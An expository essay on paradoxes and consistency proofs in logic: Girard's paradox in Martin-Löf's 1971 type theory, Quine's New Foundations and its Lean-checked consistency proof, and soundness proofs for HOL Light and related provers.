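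Girard adapted this method to System F, a type theory with quantification over all types but without a type V. In System F, an expression of type "X → X for every type X" can be applied to types more complicated than its own, so one cannot define computability for complex types from computability for simpler ones. Girard instead let X range over all "candidates", sets of expressions with the few properties the proof needs. ZF proves that these sets exist, because they are subsets of the set of expressions. Martin-Löf generalised Girard's candidates to a system with V : V, and concluded that every expression in it has a normal form.

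### Girard's paradox

The contradiction is a version of one that Cesare Burali-Forti published in 1897. The ordinals are themselves well-ordered, so if they formed a set, that ordering would have an ordinal greater than all of them. In *An intuitionistic theory of types*, written in 1972, Martin-Löf gives a type-theoretic version of Girard's argument. Instead of well-orderings, he uses a slightly broader notion of ordering, which is a type A with a transitive relation < and no infinite descending chain a₀ > a₁ > a₂ > .... No object of an ordering can be less than itself, since a > a > a > ... would be such a chain.

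1. Let U be the type of all orderings.
2. Say that an ordering A is below an ordering B if some map from A to B preserves order and some object of B is greater than all the map's values. For example, the numbers 0, 1, 2 in their usual order are below the numbers 0 to 4. Map each number to itself, and 3 is greater than all the values.
3. This relation is transitive. If f maps A to B and g maps B to C in this way, then applying f and then g maps A to C. The object of C that is greater than all the values of g is also greater than all the values of the combined map.
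4. The relation has no infinite descending chain. Suppose that A₁ is below A₀, A₂ is below A₁, and so on. Then there are maps f₀ from A₁ to A₀, f₁ from A₂ to A₁, and so on, and each Aₙ has an object aₙ greater than all the values of fₙ. It follows that a₀ > f₀(a₁) > f₀(f₁(a₂)) > ..., which is an infinite descending chain in A₀. But A₀ is an ordering and has none.
5. So U, with the relation "below", is itself an ordering. Because V : V, the type U is an object of V, and U therefore counts among the orderings that make up U.
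6. Every ordering A is below U. Map each object a of A to the ordering Aₐ of all the objects less than a. If a < b, then Aₐ is below A_b, because A_b contains everything in Aₐ and also contains a, which is greater than all of it. For the same reason every Aₐ is below A. The map therefore preserves order, and A is an object of U greater than all its values.
7. Now let A be U. Then U is below U, so an object of an ordering is less than itself, which is impossible.

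Only step 5 needs V to be an object of itself. If U contained only the orderings on types from a limited collection, and U's own type were outside that collection, the argument would show only that U is longer than every ordering in it.

The argument can be written in the 1971 system as an expression of type False. No normal expression has that type, so simplifying this one never produces a normal form. The argument therefore shows that the system is inconsistent and that Martin-Löf's normalisation theorem is false.

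Girard found the contradiction while studying System U, which adds a type of propositions to System F, and not by searching for one in Martin-Löf's system, as Thierry Coquand recounts in *Some remarks about Dependent Type Theory*. The contradiction carries over because System U can be translated into a theory with V : V. Girard thought that a weaker version, System U⁻, might be consistent, but Coquand later derived a contradiction in it from a different paradox. Hurkens (1995), in *A simplification of Girard's paradox*, then gave a much shorter proof of False in U⁻. Hurkens constructs a type and two functions that satisfy a certain equation, then uses the equation to both prove and disprove that a particular object is well-founded. Coquand's variation on this proof takes twelve short definitions.

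De Bruijn's version is simpler still if the system also has a type of trees. A tree consists of a root and a family of trees attached to it, called its immediate subtrees. Call a tree good if it differs from each of its immediate subtrees, and let T be the tree whose immediate subtrees are exactly the good trees. If T equalled one of its immediate subtrees, it would be good, and so would differ from all of them, which is a contradiction. T therefore differs from all its immediate subtrees, so it is good. But then T is one of its own immediate subtrees, so it is not good. T can be formed because V : V allows a root to have as many branches as there are good trees.

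### What was wrong with the consistency proof

*Some remarks about Dependent Type Theory* by Coquand explains that Martin-Löf could prove normalisation for an inconsistent system because the metatheory of the proof itself had a type of all types. Coquand calls the proof "formally correct", while Pistone calls it wrong. The two descriptions are compatible because each step followed from the rules of the metatheory, but the metatheory was inconsistent, so anything could be proved in it.

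A simplified version from Coquand's lecture shows where the proof uses the assumption. The proof gives every type A a predicate A′ that picks out the computable objects of A. In a theory where propositions are types, A′ is a function from A to V. For V itself, the predicate V′ takes each type X to X → V, the type of all predicates on X. But V is itself a type, so V′ must be a function from V to V, which means X → V must be an object of V. That holds only if V is an object of V, so the verification of the axiom V : V uses V : V.

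Pistone reaches the same point through set theory. In his reconstruction of the argument, a candidate is a set together with a relation between expressions and members of the set. V : V then requires the collection of all candidates to be a set that itself appears in a candidate. No such set exists in ZF or its well-known consistent extensions. Martin-Löf could not have completed this step if he had tried to write the proof out in ZF.

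This mistake was harder to see than Frege's. Frege had also argued that his system was consistent, by trying to show that every expression in it denotes exactly one thing. Pistone argues that Frege's explanation of what it means for a quantified sentence to have a denotation already presupposed that such sentences have one. Martin-Löf's definition of computability is not circular in this way, because it defines computability for each type from simpler cases.

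A resemblance between a logic and its metatheory is not always an error. Girard's proof for System F justifies quantification over all types by quantifying over all candidates, including the one being justified. Pistone observes that logicians trust this proof because they can carry it out in ZF, which they have other reasons to believe. Martin-Löf's proof has no such independent support. Pistone also conjectures that the 1971 system can formalise its entire normalisation proof. If so, the system would prove its own consistency without first deriving a contradiction, and Gödel's second theorem would be enough to show that it is inconsistent. Second-order arithmetic can carry out Girard's argument for each expression of System F separately, but not for all of them at once.

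A logician can reduce the risk by using a metatheory that looks nothing like the new logic. In the mid-1980s Coquand designed the calculus of constructions, a system close to Martin-Löf's but without V : V. Its normalisation proof is subtle and uses strong assumptions. Coquand later found that one should be able to prove its consistency by finite means, interpreting the type of propositions as the set {0, 1} and evaluating statements much as in a truth table. Such a model tells us less than normalisation does, but a person who distrusts quantification over all types can still check it. (Normalisation itself is sometimes only an assumption, as in the MetaRocq project's verification of a checker for the proof assistant Rocq.)

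### From one universe to many

Martin-Löf thanked Girard in the 1972 paper and gave up the axiom. In the revised theory, he kept V but made it a universe of "small" types. N and the finite types are small, and so is any type that the usual operations build from small types. V and the types built from it are "large". Martin-Löf explained that V could not be one of its own objects, because it would then have to exist before he had introduced it. The paradox now fails at step 5, because the type of all orderings on small types is built from V, so it is large and does not belong to itself.

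The revision weakened the theory. It no longer contained simple type theory, and Martin-Löf estimated its strength as close to that of predicative analysis, which avoids defining an object by quantifying over a collection that includes it. He could still formulate the basic notions of category theory, but he now considered the category of all categories "highly dubious".

Martin-Löf also gave a new normalisation proof, again by Tait's method. It builds up the computable small types in stages and defines, along with each one, what it means for an object of that type to be computable. V does not have to appear among them. Coquand notes that the metatheory of such proofs still tends to resemble the theory in question, so they too are conclusive only for readers who accept the metatheory. For some related systems, logicians have an independent comparison with set theory. Alexandre Miquel showed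 that a type theory with one type of propositions and two universes above it is consistent exactly if Zermelo's set theory is. (Zermelo's theory is roughly ZF without the replacement axiom.)

If there is only one universe, V, then V itself belongs to no universe. Martin-Löf therefore introduced a hierarchy of universes U₀, U₁, U₂, ..., in which each universe is an object of the next. Coquand dates this change to between 1973 and 1979. Most proof assistants based on type theory have such a hierarchy. Its main inconvenience is that a proof about the types in U₀ does not automatically apply to those in U₁. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky copied such proofs by hand in his early formalisations, but later systems let users state a theorem once for all levels.

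Many mathematicians ignore the levels when working on paper. Coquand quotes Michael Shulman, who made an incorrect argument because he overlooked the hierarchy. Since then Shulman has not accepted that a type of all types is harmless as long as one does nothing stupid, because "it's possible to do stupid things by accident".

The paradoxes can also serve as tests for proof assistants. *Library Coq.Logic.Hurkens*, part of Rocq Prover's standard library, uses Hurkens's argument to prove that Type differs from any smaller type. *Four Paradoxes and a Proof Assistant* (2026) describes a Rocq library of constructions that would prove False in a less restrictive system, and explains how the kernel's general rules block them. A kernel that accepted any of these constructions would certainly be broken, but one that rejects them all has been tested only against contradictions people already know.

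### Church's logic of 1932

Alonzo Church published a foundation for logic based on functions in 1932 and 1933, nearly forty years before Martin-Löf's first type theory. Church's system had no types, so any function could take any function, including itself, as its argument. In 1935 Church's students Stephen Kleene and Rosser proved that both it and a system Curry had introduced in 1930 were inconsistent.

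They showed that each system could list the functions on numbers that it proves to be total, that is, to have a value for every number. Let f₀, f₁, f₂, ... be such a list, and let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. If the system can prove that every function on the list is total, it can prove that g is total too, so g is on the list as some fₖ. Then fₖ(k) = g(k) = fₖ(k) + 1, which is a contradiction. Peano arithmetic avoids this contradiction because it can list the functions it proves total but cannot prove that every function on the list is total.

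Curry later found a shorter argument. For any statement B, let r be the function that takes x to "x(x) implies B", and let X be r(r). Then X simplifies to "X implies B". If X holds, then X implies B, so B holds. This proves "X implies B", which is X itself, and therefore B. Church's later system of 1940 prevents this by giving every function a type. Pistone explains that an expression applied to itself would need both a type A and the type of functions from A to something else, but each expression in this system has only one type.

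Church's system lasted about three years and Curry's about five, while Martin-Löf's lasted less than a year. Frege's had lasted nine, from the publication of its first volume in 1893 to Russell's letter. These times depend on how many people were working with each system and what they were trying to do, so they are a poor guide to how long a newly designed logic should survive before anyone trusts it. Kleene and Rosser were developing arithmetic in Church's logic when they began to study what it could prove about its own functions. Girard was working on a related system. In both cases the contradiction came from reconstructing a known paradox in a new language, and in Martin-Löf's case a normalisation proof had apparently ruled out any contradiction.

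## Quine's New Foundations, unresolved for 87 years

In 1937 the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine proposed a set theory in "New Foundations for Mathematical Logic". Logicians call the theory NF, after the paper's title. Girard found a contradiction in Martin-Löf's first type theory in less than a year, but nobody found one in NF. Nobody could prove NF consistent either, until Randall Holmes devised a proof. Sky Wilshaw finished checking the hard part of it in Lean in 2024.

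### Erasing the types

NF grew out of the simple theory of types, or TST, which Tarski proposed in about 1930. Type 0 contains individuals, about which the theory assumes nothing. Type 1 contains sets of individuals, type 2 contains sets of those sets, and so on. The formula x ∈ y ("x is a member of y") is grammatical only if the type of y is one higher than that of x, and x = y only if the types are the same. The axioms are that sets of the same type with the same members are equal, and that for every formula φ(x), the set {x : φ(x)} exists one type above x. Russell's set of all sets that are not members of themselves can't be defined in TST, because x ∉ x is ungrammatical.

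The types cause a lot of repetition. TST has a separate empty set in every type from 1 up. It also has a separate number 3, which Frege had defined as the set of all three-membered sets, in every type from 2 up. Raising every type in a theorem by one gives another theorem. Holmes (2026), in *Some context for the recent proof of the consistency of Quine’s set*, compares this to "a hall of mirrors". Quine proposed to treat all the copies of an object as one object. His theory, NF, has no types, a single axiom of extensionality, and a set {x : φ(x)} for every formula φ that results from erasing the types in a formula of TST.

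Logicians call such formulas stratified. A formula is stratified if one can assign a natural number to each of its variables so that

- x and y have the same number wherever x = y occurs;
- the number of y is one greater than the number of x wherever x ∈ y occurs.

The formula "y has exactly one member" can be written as "for some z, for every w, w ∈ y if and only if w = z". Assigning 0 to w and z and 1 to y satisfies both conditions, so NF has a set of all one-membered sets, which is Frege's number 1. The formula x = x is also stratified, so there is a set V of all objects, and V is a member of itself. (Stratification restricts only the formulas that define sets, so V ∈ V is a legitimate sentence.) Russell's formula x ∉ x is unstratified because the number assigned to x would have to be one greater than itself, so no axiom provides the corresponding set.

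Theodore Hailperin showed in 1944 that finitely many of NF's set-existence axioms imply all the rest. One can therefore state NF as a short list of axioms about complements, intersections and other simple sets, without mentioning stratification. This suggests that the restriction is more than a trick of notation.

### How NF avoids the other paradoxes

Cantor's theorem, that a set always has more subsets than members, seems to fail for the universal set V, since every subset of V is also a member of V. Cantor's proof starts with a function f that pairs each x in a set A with a subset of A, then forms the set of all x in A that are not in f(x). A function is a set of ordered pairs, and in NF the two halves of a pair must normally have the same number. But x ∉ f(x) requires f(x) to have a number one higher than x, so the formula is unstratified and NF does not guarantee that the set exists.

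The proof does work if f is defined on the one-membered sets {x} instead of the objects x. NF therefore proves that A has more subsets than one-membered subsets. For V, this means there are fewer one-membered sets than objects. The rule that takes x to {x} pairs each object with its own one-membered set, but the rule's definition is unstratified, and in NF no function corresponds to it. Logicians write Tm for the number of one-membered subsets of a set with m members. In ZFC, Tm always equals m, but in NF it can be smaller.

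The Burali-Forti paradox fails for a similar reason. NF has a set of all ordinals, and the ordering of this set has an ordinal Ω. The paradox depends on the lemma that the ordinals less than α, in their usual order, have the ordinal α. The usual proof is by induction, but induction in NF works only for properties that define sets, and this property is unstratified. NF proves instead that the ordinals less than α have the ordinal T(T(α)), where T replaces each object in an ordering with the set containing only that object. T(T(Ω)) is therefore less than Ω, which is odd but not contradictory.

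Applying T repeatedly gives an endless descending sequence, Ω > T(T(Ω)) > T(T(T(T(Ω)))) > ..., among ordinals that NF proves to be well-ordered. The sequence is not a set, so NF cannot derive a contradiction from it. In 1950, Rosser and Hao Wang showed that every model of NF contains some structure that is well-founded within the model but not in fact (Forster 2025, *Quine's Set Theory NF*). This result ruled out the most straightforward ways of building a model.

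### The system of 1940

Quine's book *Mathematical Logic* (1940) added classes to NF. Every condition on sets, stratified or not, determines a class, but only some classes are sets and can be members of other classes. A class is a set if a stratified formula defines it, and in 1940 Quine let the quantifiers in that formula range over all classes.

In 1942 Rosser derived the Burali-Forti paradox in this system. An ordering is well-ordered here if every non-empty class of its objects has a first member. This definition is stratified, so the ordinals of such orderings still form a set. But unstratified conditions now determine classes, so induction works for them too. One can therefore prove the lemma about the ordinals less than α in its original form, and it follows that Ω is less than itself.

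Wang repaired the system in 1950 by letting the quantifiers in the defining formula range over sets only, and Quine adopted the change in the 1951 edition. Wang also proved that the repaired system is consistent if NF is. The two systems Quine published three years apart shared a central idea and an explanation of how they avoid Russell's paradox, but the range of some quantifiers made the later one inconsistent.

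### Specker's refutation of choice

In 1953 Ernst Specker proved that the axiom of choice is false in NF. Suppose choice holds. Then any two sizes are comparable, and every non-empty set of sizes has a smallest member. A set of size m has 2^(Tm) subsets, so 2^k exists only for sizes k up to T|V|, the number of one-membered sets. Since every object in NF is a subset of V, 2^(T|V|) is |V|.

1. Starting from a size m, form the sequence m, 2^m, 2^(2^m), ..., and stop at the first size k for which 2^k does not exist. The sequence from |V| stops immediately, because |V| is greater than T|V|. Let m be the smallest size whose sequence is finite, and let n be the length of that sequence.
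2. Applying T to each term gives the first Tn terms of the sequence that starts from Tm. The last term k of the old sequence is greater than T|V|, so 2^(Tk) exists and is at least T|V|. If it is greater, the new sequence stops there. If it equals T|V|, one more term follows, namely |V|. The new sequence therefore has Tn + 1 or Tn + 2 terms.
3. This sequence is finite too, so m is at most Tm. Then m = Tp for some p, whose sequence is also finite. So m is at most p, and Tm is at most Tp, which is m. Hence m = Tm.
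4. The two sequences are therefore the same, and n is Tn + 1 or Tn + 2. But T respects addition and leaves 0, 1, 2 and 3 unchanged, so n and Tn have the same remainder on division by 3. This is a contradiction.

(In ordinary mathematics step 4 would be unnecessary, because n = Tn for every natural number n. Rosser proposed this as an extra axiom for NF, which cannot prove it.)

It follows that NF proves that there are infinitely many objects, because NF proves choice for finite sets, and choice would therefore hold for V if V were finite. Quine had given a simpler argument for infinity, based on the empty set, the set containing it, the set containing that, and so on. But this sequence has no stratified definition, so his argument shows only that every model of NF is infinite, not that NF itself proves there are infinitely many objects.

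Specker's result has been beyond dispute for decades, and Forster points to a machine-checked version of it in the proof system Metamath. The result made a consistency proof for NF much harder to find. According to Forster, almost every proposed argument for consistency failed because no one could explain why it would not also prove NF consistent with the axiom of choice.

### Jensen's proof with atoms

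In 1962 Specker published a more encouraging theorem, that NF is consistent if and only if TST remains consistent when the ambiguity scheme is added. This scheme consists of all sentences of the form "φ if and only if φ⁺", where φ is a sentence of TST and φ⁺ is the same sentence with every type raised by one. The scheme requires more than the symmetry Quine had noticed, which concerned only theorems. In a model of TST with one individual, for example, type 1 has two objects, so "there is exactly one object" is true of type 0 and false of type 1.

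In 1969 Ronald Jensen used a version of this theorem to prove that NFU is consistent. NFU differs from NF only in allowing many distinct objects without members. These objects are called atoms or urelements, and extensionality applies only to sets that have members. The proof uses the levels V₀, V₁, V₂, ... of ordinary set theory, which are built like the stages of L except that each new level contains all subsets of the one before.

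1. Choose any increasing sequence of levels and let them serve as types 0, 1, 2, and so on. If V₃ and V₇ are neighbours in the sequence, V₇ contains every subset of V₃ and much else. Treat everything else as atoms. The result is a model of TST with atoms.
2. Take finitely many sentences that mention only the first n types. Their truth depends only on which n levels play those types, so each choice of n levels yields one of finitely many patterns of true and false.
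3. By Ramsey's theorem, there is an infinite collection of levels from which every choice of n yields the same pattern. Use these levels as the types. Raising the types in one of the sentences by one amounts to choosing n different levels from the collection, so its truth does not change.
4. Any finite part of the ambiguity scheme therefore holds in some model. A contradiction would use only a finite part, so the whole scheme is consistent with TST with atoms, and NFU is consistent.

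Jensen also showed that NFU remains consistent when one adds either the axioms of infinity and choice or the negation of infinity. Specker's argument does not apply to NFU, because with atoms V can have more members than subsets. Holmes considers NFU with infinity and choice an adequate foundation for mathematics, and observes that logicians can examine its models to see how it avoids the usual paradoxes.

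This was good evidence that stratification did not cause any contradiction in NF, but it did not settle whether the full axiom of extensionality did. *NF at (Nearly) 75* (Forster 2010) still described the question as open, even though systems that seemed very similar to NF had been proved consistent.

### Tangled type theory

Jensen's proof needs atoms because it skips levels. Without them, type 1 would have to contain exactly the subsets of type 0, and one could not freely choose which levels to use. In 1995 Holmes described tangled type theory, or TTT, which allows skipping levels without atoms. In TTT, the formula x ∈ y is grammatical whenever y has a higher type than x, even if the difference is more than one. For every increasing sequence of types, the axioms of TST hold with those types in place of 0, 1, 2, and so on.

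A set of type 5 therefore has members of types 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its members of any one of these types determine the set completely.

Holmes proved that TTT is consistent if and only if NF is. Using a copy of a whole model of NF as each type gives a model of TTT. The other direction repeats Jensen's argument, with the types of TTT in place of the levels of set theory.

A model cannot be built in the natural way, by making each type the collection of all subsets of the one below. Type 2 would have to contain all the subsets of type 1 and also correspond exactly to the subsets of type 0. But type 1 has as many members as type 0 has subsets, so by Cantor's theorem type 2 would be too large. Most types must therefore omit most subsets of the types below, while keeping every subset that a formula defines. The omissions must also match, because each collection of type 0 members must correspond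 to only one collection of type 1 members. Holmes found TTT so strange that its discovery ended "any belief that NF was consistent", as well as any belief that it was inconsistent.

In 2010, Holmes announced a proof that New Foundations is consistent. It depends on permutations, which Cohen had also used to make the axiom of choice fail. *New Foundations is consistent* (Wilshaw 2024) describes the version that Lean checked. This version adds a level of objects below type 0. They are called atoms, though they are not atoms in Jensen's sense, and they are grouped into large blocks called litters. A set of type α has a preferred lower type β. Its members of type β determine its members of every other lower type, which are largely filler drawn from the litters. This ensures extensionality.

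To control which sets exist, Holmes used the permutations of the objects that preserve the whole structure. In the smallest version of the construction, a set belongs to the model only if it has a countable support, which is a countable collection of objects such that every such permutation that fixes each of them also fixes the set. All types must have the same size, and each type can be constructed only after this is proved for the lower ones. The proof counts sets, treating two as the same if a permutation takes one to the other. This requires many permutations, and most of the work is proving a theorem that provides them.

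### The check in Lean

By 2022 the proof was twelve years old and still not generally accepted. That February, in *The consistency of NF in Lean?*, Chow (2022) reported asking Holmes about formalising it to settle the remaining doubts, and learning that Holmes had just had the same idea. In lecture slides that April, Holmes (2022) called the proof "claimed and not very approachable". Wilshaw completed the formalisation in 2024.

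Lean checked that a structure satisfies twelve axioms at every choice of types. One is extensionality, and the other eleven are set-existence axioms based on Hailperin's list. Ten of those never assert that a set exists at a lower type than the sets it is built from, and Wilshaw says their consistency is relatively easy to prove. The remaining one, type lowering, needed a different kind of argument.

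The inference from this model to the consistency of NF was still proved only on paper. It uses Hailperin's theorem, the Ramsey argument and Specker's theorem of 1962. The risk of error is much smaller here than in the construction of the model, because the arguments are short and logicians have known them for decades. The Lean community's *New Foundations is consistent* sets out the project's plan, which includes breaking these arguments into lemmas that Lean can check. Someone also has to confirm that the Lean statements express the intended axioms, and Holmes has done so.

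The proof assumes ZFC. Lean's logic is stronger, but Wilshaw explains that the construction uses the extra strength only for convenience. The construction relies heavily on the axiom of choice, even though it produces a model of a theory that refutes choice.

Formalising the proof changed how Holmes and Wilshaw presented it. The project's summary page on Reservoir, *New Foundations is consistent*, mentions many alterations and additions to suit Lean's type theory. For example, a set theorist can treat an infinite size as a particular ordinal, but in Lean a size is a class of types whose elements can be paired one to one, so Wilshaw had to supply the orderings separately. Joining the types into a single model takes a set theorist almost no effort, but it was laborious in Lean because the construction of each type depends on several facts about all the earlier ones. In February 2025, Forster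 cited the twenty-second version of Holmes and Wilshaw's preprint of the argument.

The construction also shows that NF proves no false sentences of arithmetic. Any countable collection of objects of one type has a countable support and is therefore a set in the model, so the model's natural numbers are the ordinary ones. Wilshaw's form of the equivalence between NF and TTT allows for additional axioms, so one can add every true sentence of arithmetic to NF without contradiction, which would be impossible if NF proved a false one.

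In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a different proof, based on an argument that NFU with infinity can interpret NF. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 converted the argument into Lean, according to a wiki on small Turing machines that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes for both results. By the interpretation lemma, a contradiction in NF would yield one in NFU with infinity. Jensen's methods reduce the consistency of that theory to that of TST with infinity, which is far weaker than ZFC. Someone who doubts ZFC can therefore now accept NF on the basis of simple type theory. The Lean proof concerns NF itself, so it does not depend on the step that Wilshaw left on paper.

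### Survival as evidence

For most of NF's history, one reason to think it consistent was that nobody had refuted it. Forster lists Church, Dana Scott, Solomon Feferman and Solovay among the people who took an interest in it, and Rosser's 1953 textbook, *Logic for Mathematicians*, developed ordinary mathematics in NF. Such people would probably have found any contradiction that was short or closely resembled a known paradox. After 1969, however, Jensen's models were better evidence than the passage of time that NF had no contradiction closely resembling a known paradox.

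NF with the axiom of choice shows that years without a known contradiction are weak evidence of consistency. Choice was a natural axiom to add, and from 1937 to 1953 nobody knew of a contradiction in the combined system. In 1952, anyone judging by survival alone would have trusted it as much as NF. Specker's contradiction involves repeated powers of 2 and remainders on division by 3, so anyone looking for a new version of Russell's paradox would probably have missed it. It doesn't affect the system in Rosser's textbook, because Rosser had cautiously assumed choice only for countable collections. Holmes reports that this system is consistent.

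The AI-generated proof of 2026 came with a 192-state Turing machine that halts if and only if NF is inconsistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a similar 215-state machine for ZF, which goes through all possible proofs and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. Some machines with only five states halt after more than 47 million steps, so even a very long run of the NF machine without halting would be weak evidence that it never halts.

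## Higher-order logic and the verified prover Candle

Every machine-checked proof described so far relies on the program that checked it. Harrison recalls in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) that at least once, someone announced that a theorem prover had solved an open problem when the result was due to a bug in the prover. Ruling out such bugs requires a proof that extends from the meaning of the logic to the instructions the processor executes. Logicians now have such a proof for Candle, a proof assistant for higher-order logic.

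Higher-order logic, or HOL, is Church's type theory of 1940 with type variables added. Mike Gordon proposed it as a logic for proof assistants in the late 1980s. Its implementations include HOL4, Isabelle/HOL and John Harrison's HOL Light. HOL Light was one of the main tools used in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres.

### Ten rules and three axioms

HOL Light starts with two types, bool for truth values and ind for an unspecified infinite collection of individuals. If σ and τ are types, so is σ → τ, the type of functions from σ to τ. A type variable α stands for any type, so one theorem about lists of α covers lists of anything. A term is a variable, a constant, an application f(a) or an abstraction λx.t, and each term has exactly one type. Statements are terms of type bool, so "p if and only if q" is the equation p = q.

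A theorem has the form Γ ⊢ p, which means that p follows from the finite set of assumptions Γ. The kernel has ten rules:

| Rule | From | Conclude |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | nothing | ⊢ t = t |
| TRANS | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u |
| MK_COMB | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ u = v | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s(u) = t(v) |
| ABS | Γ ⊢ s = t, with x not free in Γ | Γ ⊢ (λx.s) = (λx.t) |
| BETA | nothing | ⊢ (λx.t)(x) = t |
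| ASSUME | nothing | {p} ⊢ p |
| EQ_MP | Γ ⊢ p = q and Δ ⊢ p | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ q |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM | Γ ⊢ p and Δ ⊢ q | (Γ without q) ∪ (Δ without p) ⊢ p = q |
| INST | Γ ⊢ p | the same with terms in place of variables |
| INST_TYPE | Γ ⊢ p | the same with types in place of type variables |

None of these rules mentions "and", "not" or "for all", because HOL Light defines them from equality. True is the equation (λp.p) = (λp.p). "P(x) for all x" is the equation P = (λx.True), and False is "p for all p". Three axioms complete the system:

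- Extensionality: (λx.f(x)) = f.
- Choice: if P(x), then P(εP). The constant ε takes a property and returns something that has it, if anything does.
- Infinity: some function from ind to ind never takes the same value twice, yet misses at least one value.

HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml code. Only the kernel can create objects of type "theorem", and it does so only by applying a rule, an axiom or a definition. The rest of the system, including every tool that searches for proofs, has to call the kernel to create a theorem. An error in those tools may cause a proof attempt to fail, but it should not produce a false theorem.

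### Types as sets

The standard model of HOL interprets each type as a non-empty set and each term as a member of the set for its type. The type bool becomes a set with two members, true and false, and ind becomes an infinite set. The type σ → τ becomes the set of all functions from the set for σ to the set for τ. A type variable can stand for any non-empty set. The sets must be non-empty because ε has to return an object of the right type even when nothing has the property.

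Γ ⊢ p is valid if p is true under every assignment of sets to type variables, and of members to ordinary variables, that makes all of Γ true. The soundness proof goes rule by rule, as it did for Q. ABS is a good example because it has a side condition. Suppose Γ ⊢ s = t is valid and x is not free in Γ.

1. Take any assignment that makes everything in Γ true.
2. Let m be any member of the set for x's type. Change the value of x to m and leave the rest of the assignment alone. Everything in Γ is still true, because x does not occur free there.
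3. The premise is valid, so s and t have the same value under the changed assignment.
4. The term λx.s denotes the function that takes each m to the value of s when x is m, and λx.t does the same with t. By step 3 the two functions agree at every m. They are therefore the same function, and (λx.s) = (λx.t) is true under the original assignment.

Without the side condition, step 2 fails and the rule leads to a contradiction. ASSUME gives {x = 0} ⊢ x = 0. The unrestricted rule would give {x = 0} ⊢ (λx.x) = (λx.0), and applying both functions to 1 gives {x = 0} ⊢ 1 = 0. Substituting 0 for x turns the assumption into 0 = 0, which is provable, so 1 = 0 would be a theorem.

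INST_TYPE needs the longest argument. In HOL, two variables with the same name but different types are different variables, so the term λx.x is a constant function when the first x has type bool and the second has type α. If INST_TYPE replaced α with bool without renaming either variable, the term would become the identity function. The constant function applied to True gives x, but the identity function gives True, so the rule would prove that every x of type bool equals True. Past versions of HOL contained errors of this kind.

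The model needs only Zermelo's set theory. HOL defines the natural numbers as the smallest collection in ind that contains a zero and is closed under a successor function. Since the model includes every subset of ind, that collection is an exact copy of the ordinary natural numbers. Anyone who accepts the set theory can therefore accept that HOL's theorems of arithmetic are true, as well as that HOL is consistent.

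### Harrison's two theorems

Harrison formalised this argument in HOL Light itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so Harrison proved two related statements instead.

The first is that ordinary HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent. Without that axiom, ind can be a set with one member. Then bool has two members, bool → bool has four, (bool → bool) → bool has sixteen, and every other type is finite too. All these sets fit inside one countably infinite set, and ordinary HOL can prove that such a set exists.

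The second proof shows that full HOL is consistent, but it uses an added axiom, I. If ind is infinite, the model needs the set of natural numbers, the set of its subsets (its power set), the power set of that, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any single set is large enough to hold them all. The axiom I is that some set is larger than the set of natural numbers and larger than the power set of every set smaller than itself. ZF proves that such a set exists, so I is a mild assumption by the standards of set theory. The two formal proofs are the same until the last step, where the proof for full HOL has to model the axiom of infinity.

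Neither theorem will reassure someone who doubts HOL, but Harrison was mainly concerned with programming errors. Almost all the known errors in HOL kernels involved renaming variables, and such errors produce a contradiction whether or not the logic has an axiom of infinity. The first theorem therefore addresses most of the practical risk without assuming anything beyond HOL.

A bug in HOL Light might have made it accept an invalid proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen anywhere else would appear in exactly this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which implements a similar logic in a very different way and probably does not have the same bugs.

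The 2006 work did not cover the rules for adding definitions. It also concerned a hand translation of the OCaml code into logical functions, not the code itself, and the translation lacked some of OCaml's features. For example, OCaml let programs alter a string after creating it, so the kernel's protection of types and terms was imperfect.

### Set theory as a hypothesis

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, closed the first gap and much of the second. They worked in HOL4 and formalised the logic of HOL Light. Where Harrison had added an axiom to the prover, they put the set theory into the theorems as a hypothesis. They define what it means for a relation "x is a member of y" to satisfy extensionality, separation, power set, union and pairing. The results then have this form:

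- If some relation satisfies these five axioms, then HOL without infinity is consistent.
- If, in addition, some set in the sense of that relation is infinite, then full HOL is consistent.

A reader can see from the statement what each theorem depends on, and an error in the hypothesis could not damage anything else proved in HOL4. The hypothesis of the first theorem is also provable. Let the sets be the natural numbers, and let n be a member of m if the digit for 2ⁿ in the binary form of m is 1. The number 3 is 11 in binary, so its members are 0 and 1. Its subsets are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the number with exactly those members is 15. All five axioms hold, but every number has finitely many members, so this relation does not satisfy the extra hypothesis of the second theorem. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent HOL cannot prove that any relation does. (MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine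 Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) derived such a set theory from a simpler axiom.)

In *Soundness of the Q0 proof system for higher-order logic*, Schlichtkrull later copied the five axioms into Isabelle/HOL and showed that two axiomatisations of set theory already there satisfy them. This is evidence that the hypothesis is stated correctly.

Proving soundness, unlike proving consistency, does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. Soundness means only that every derivable sentence is true in every model of the axioms, which holds even if the axioms have no models. Kumar and colleagues compare it with the uncontroversial textbook proof in set theory that first-order logic is sound.

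### New definitions

Users of HOL routinely define new constants and types, and each definition adds an axiom. A flawed rule for definitions can therefore make a sound logic inconsistent. Early versions of HOL let the right-hand side of a definition contain type variables that did not occur in the type of the new constant. A user could then define a constant c of type bool as "any two objects of type α are equal". The same constant c would be true when α is a type with one object and false when α is bool.

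Kumar and colleagues call a definition sound if every model of the theory before the definition can be extended to a model of the theory after it, without changing what the old symbols mean. The extended model gives a new constant the value of the term that defines it. To define a new type, the user picks out some objects of an existing type and must first prove that at least one such object exists. The model then interprets the new type as the set of those objects. The formal proof took about 400 lines for types and about 200 for constants. The rule that lets users add any axiom has no such proof, so Kumar and colleagues treated HOL Light's three axioms one at a time.

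They also found several errors in an earlier formal description of HOL's semantics. That description was written for a system called ProofPower, and its writers had not proved anything from it.

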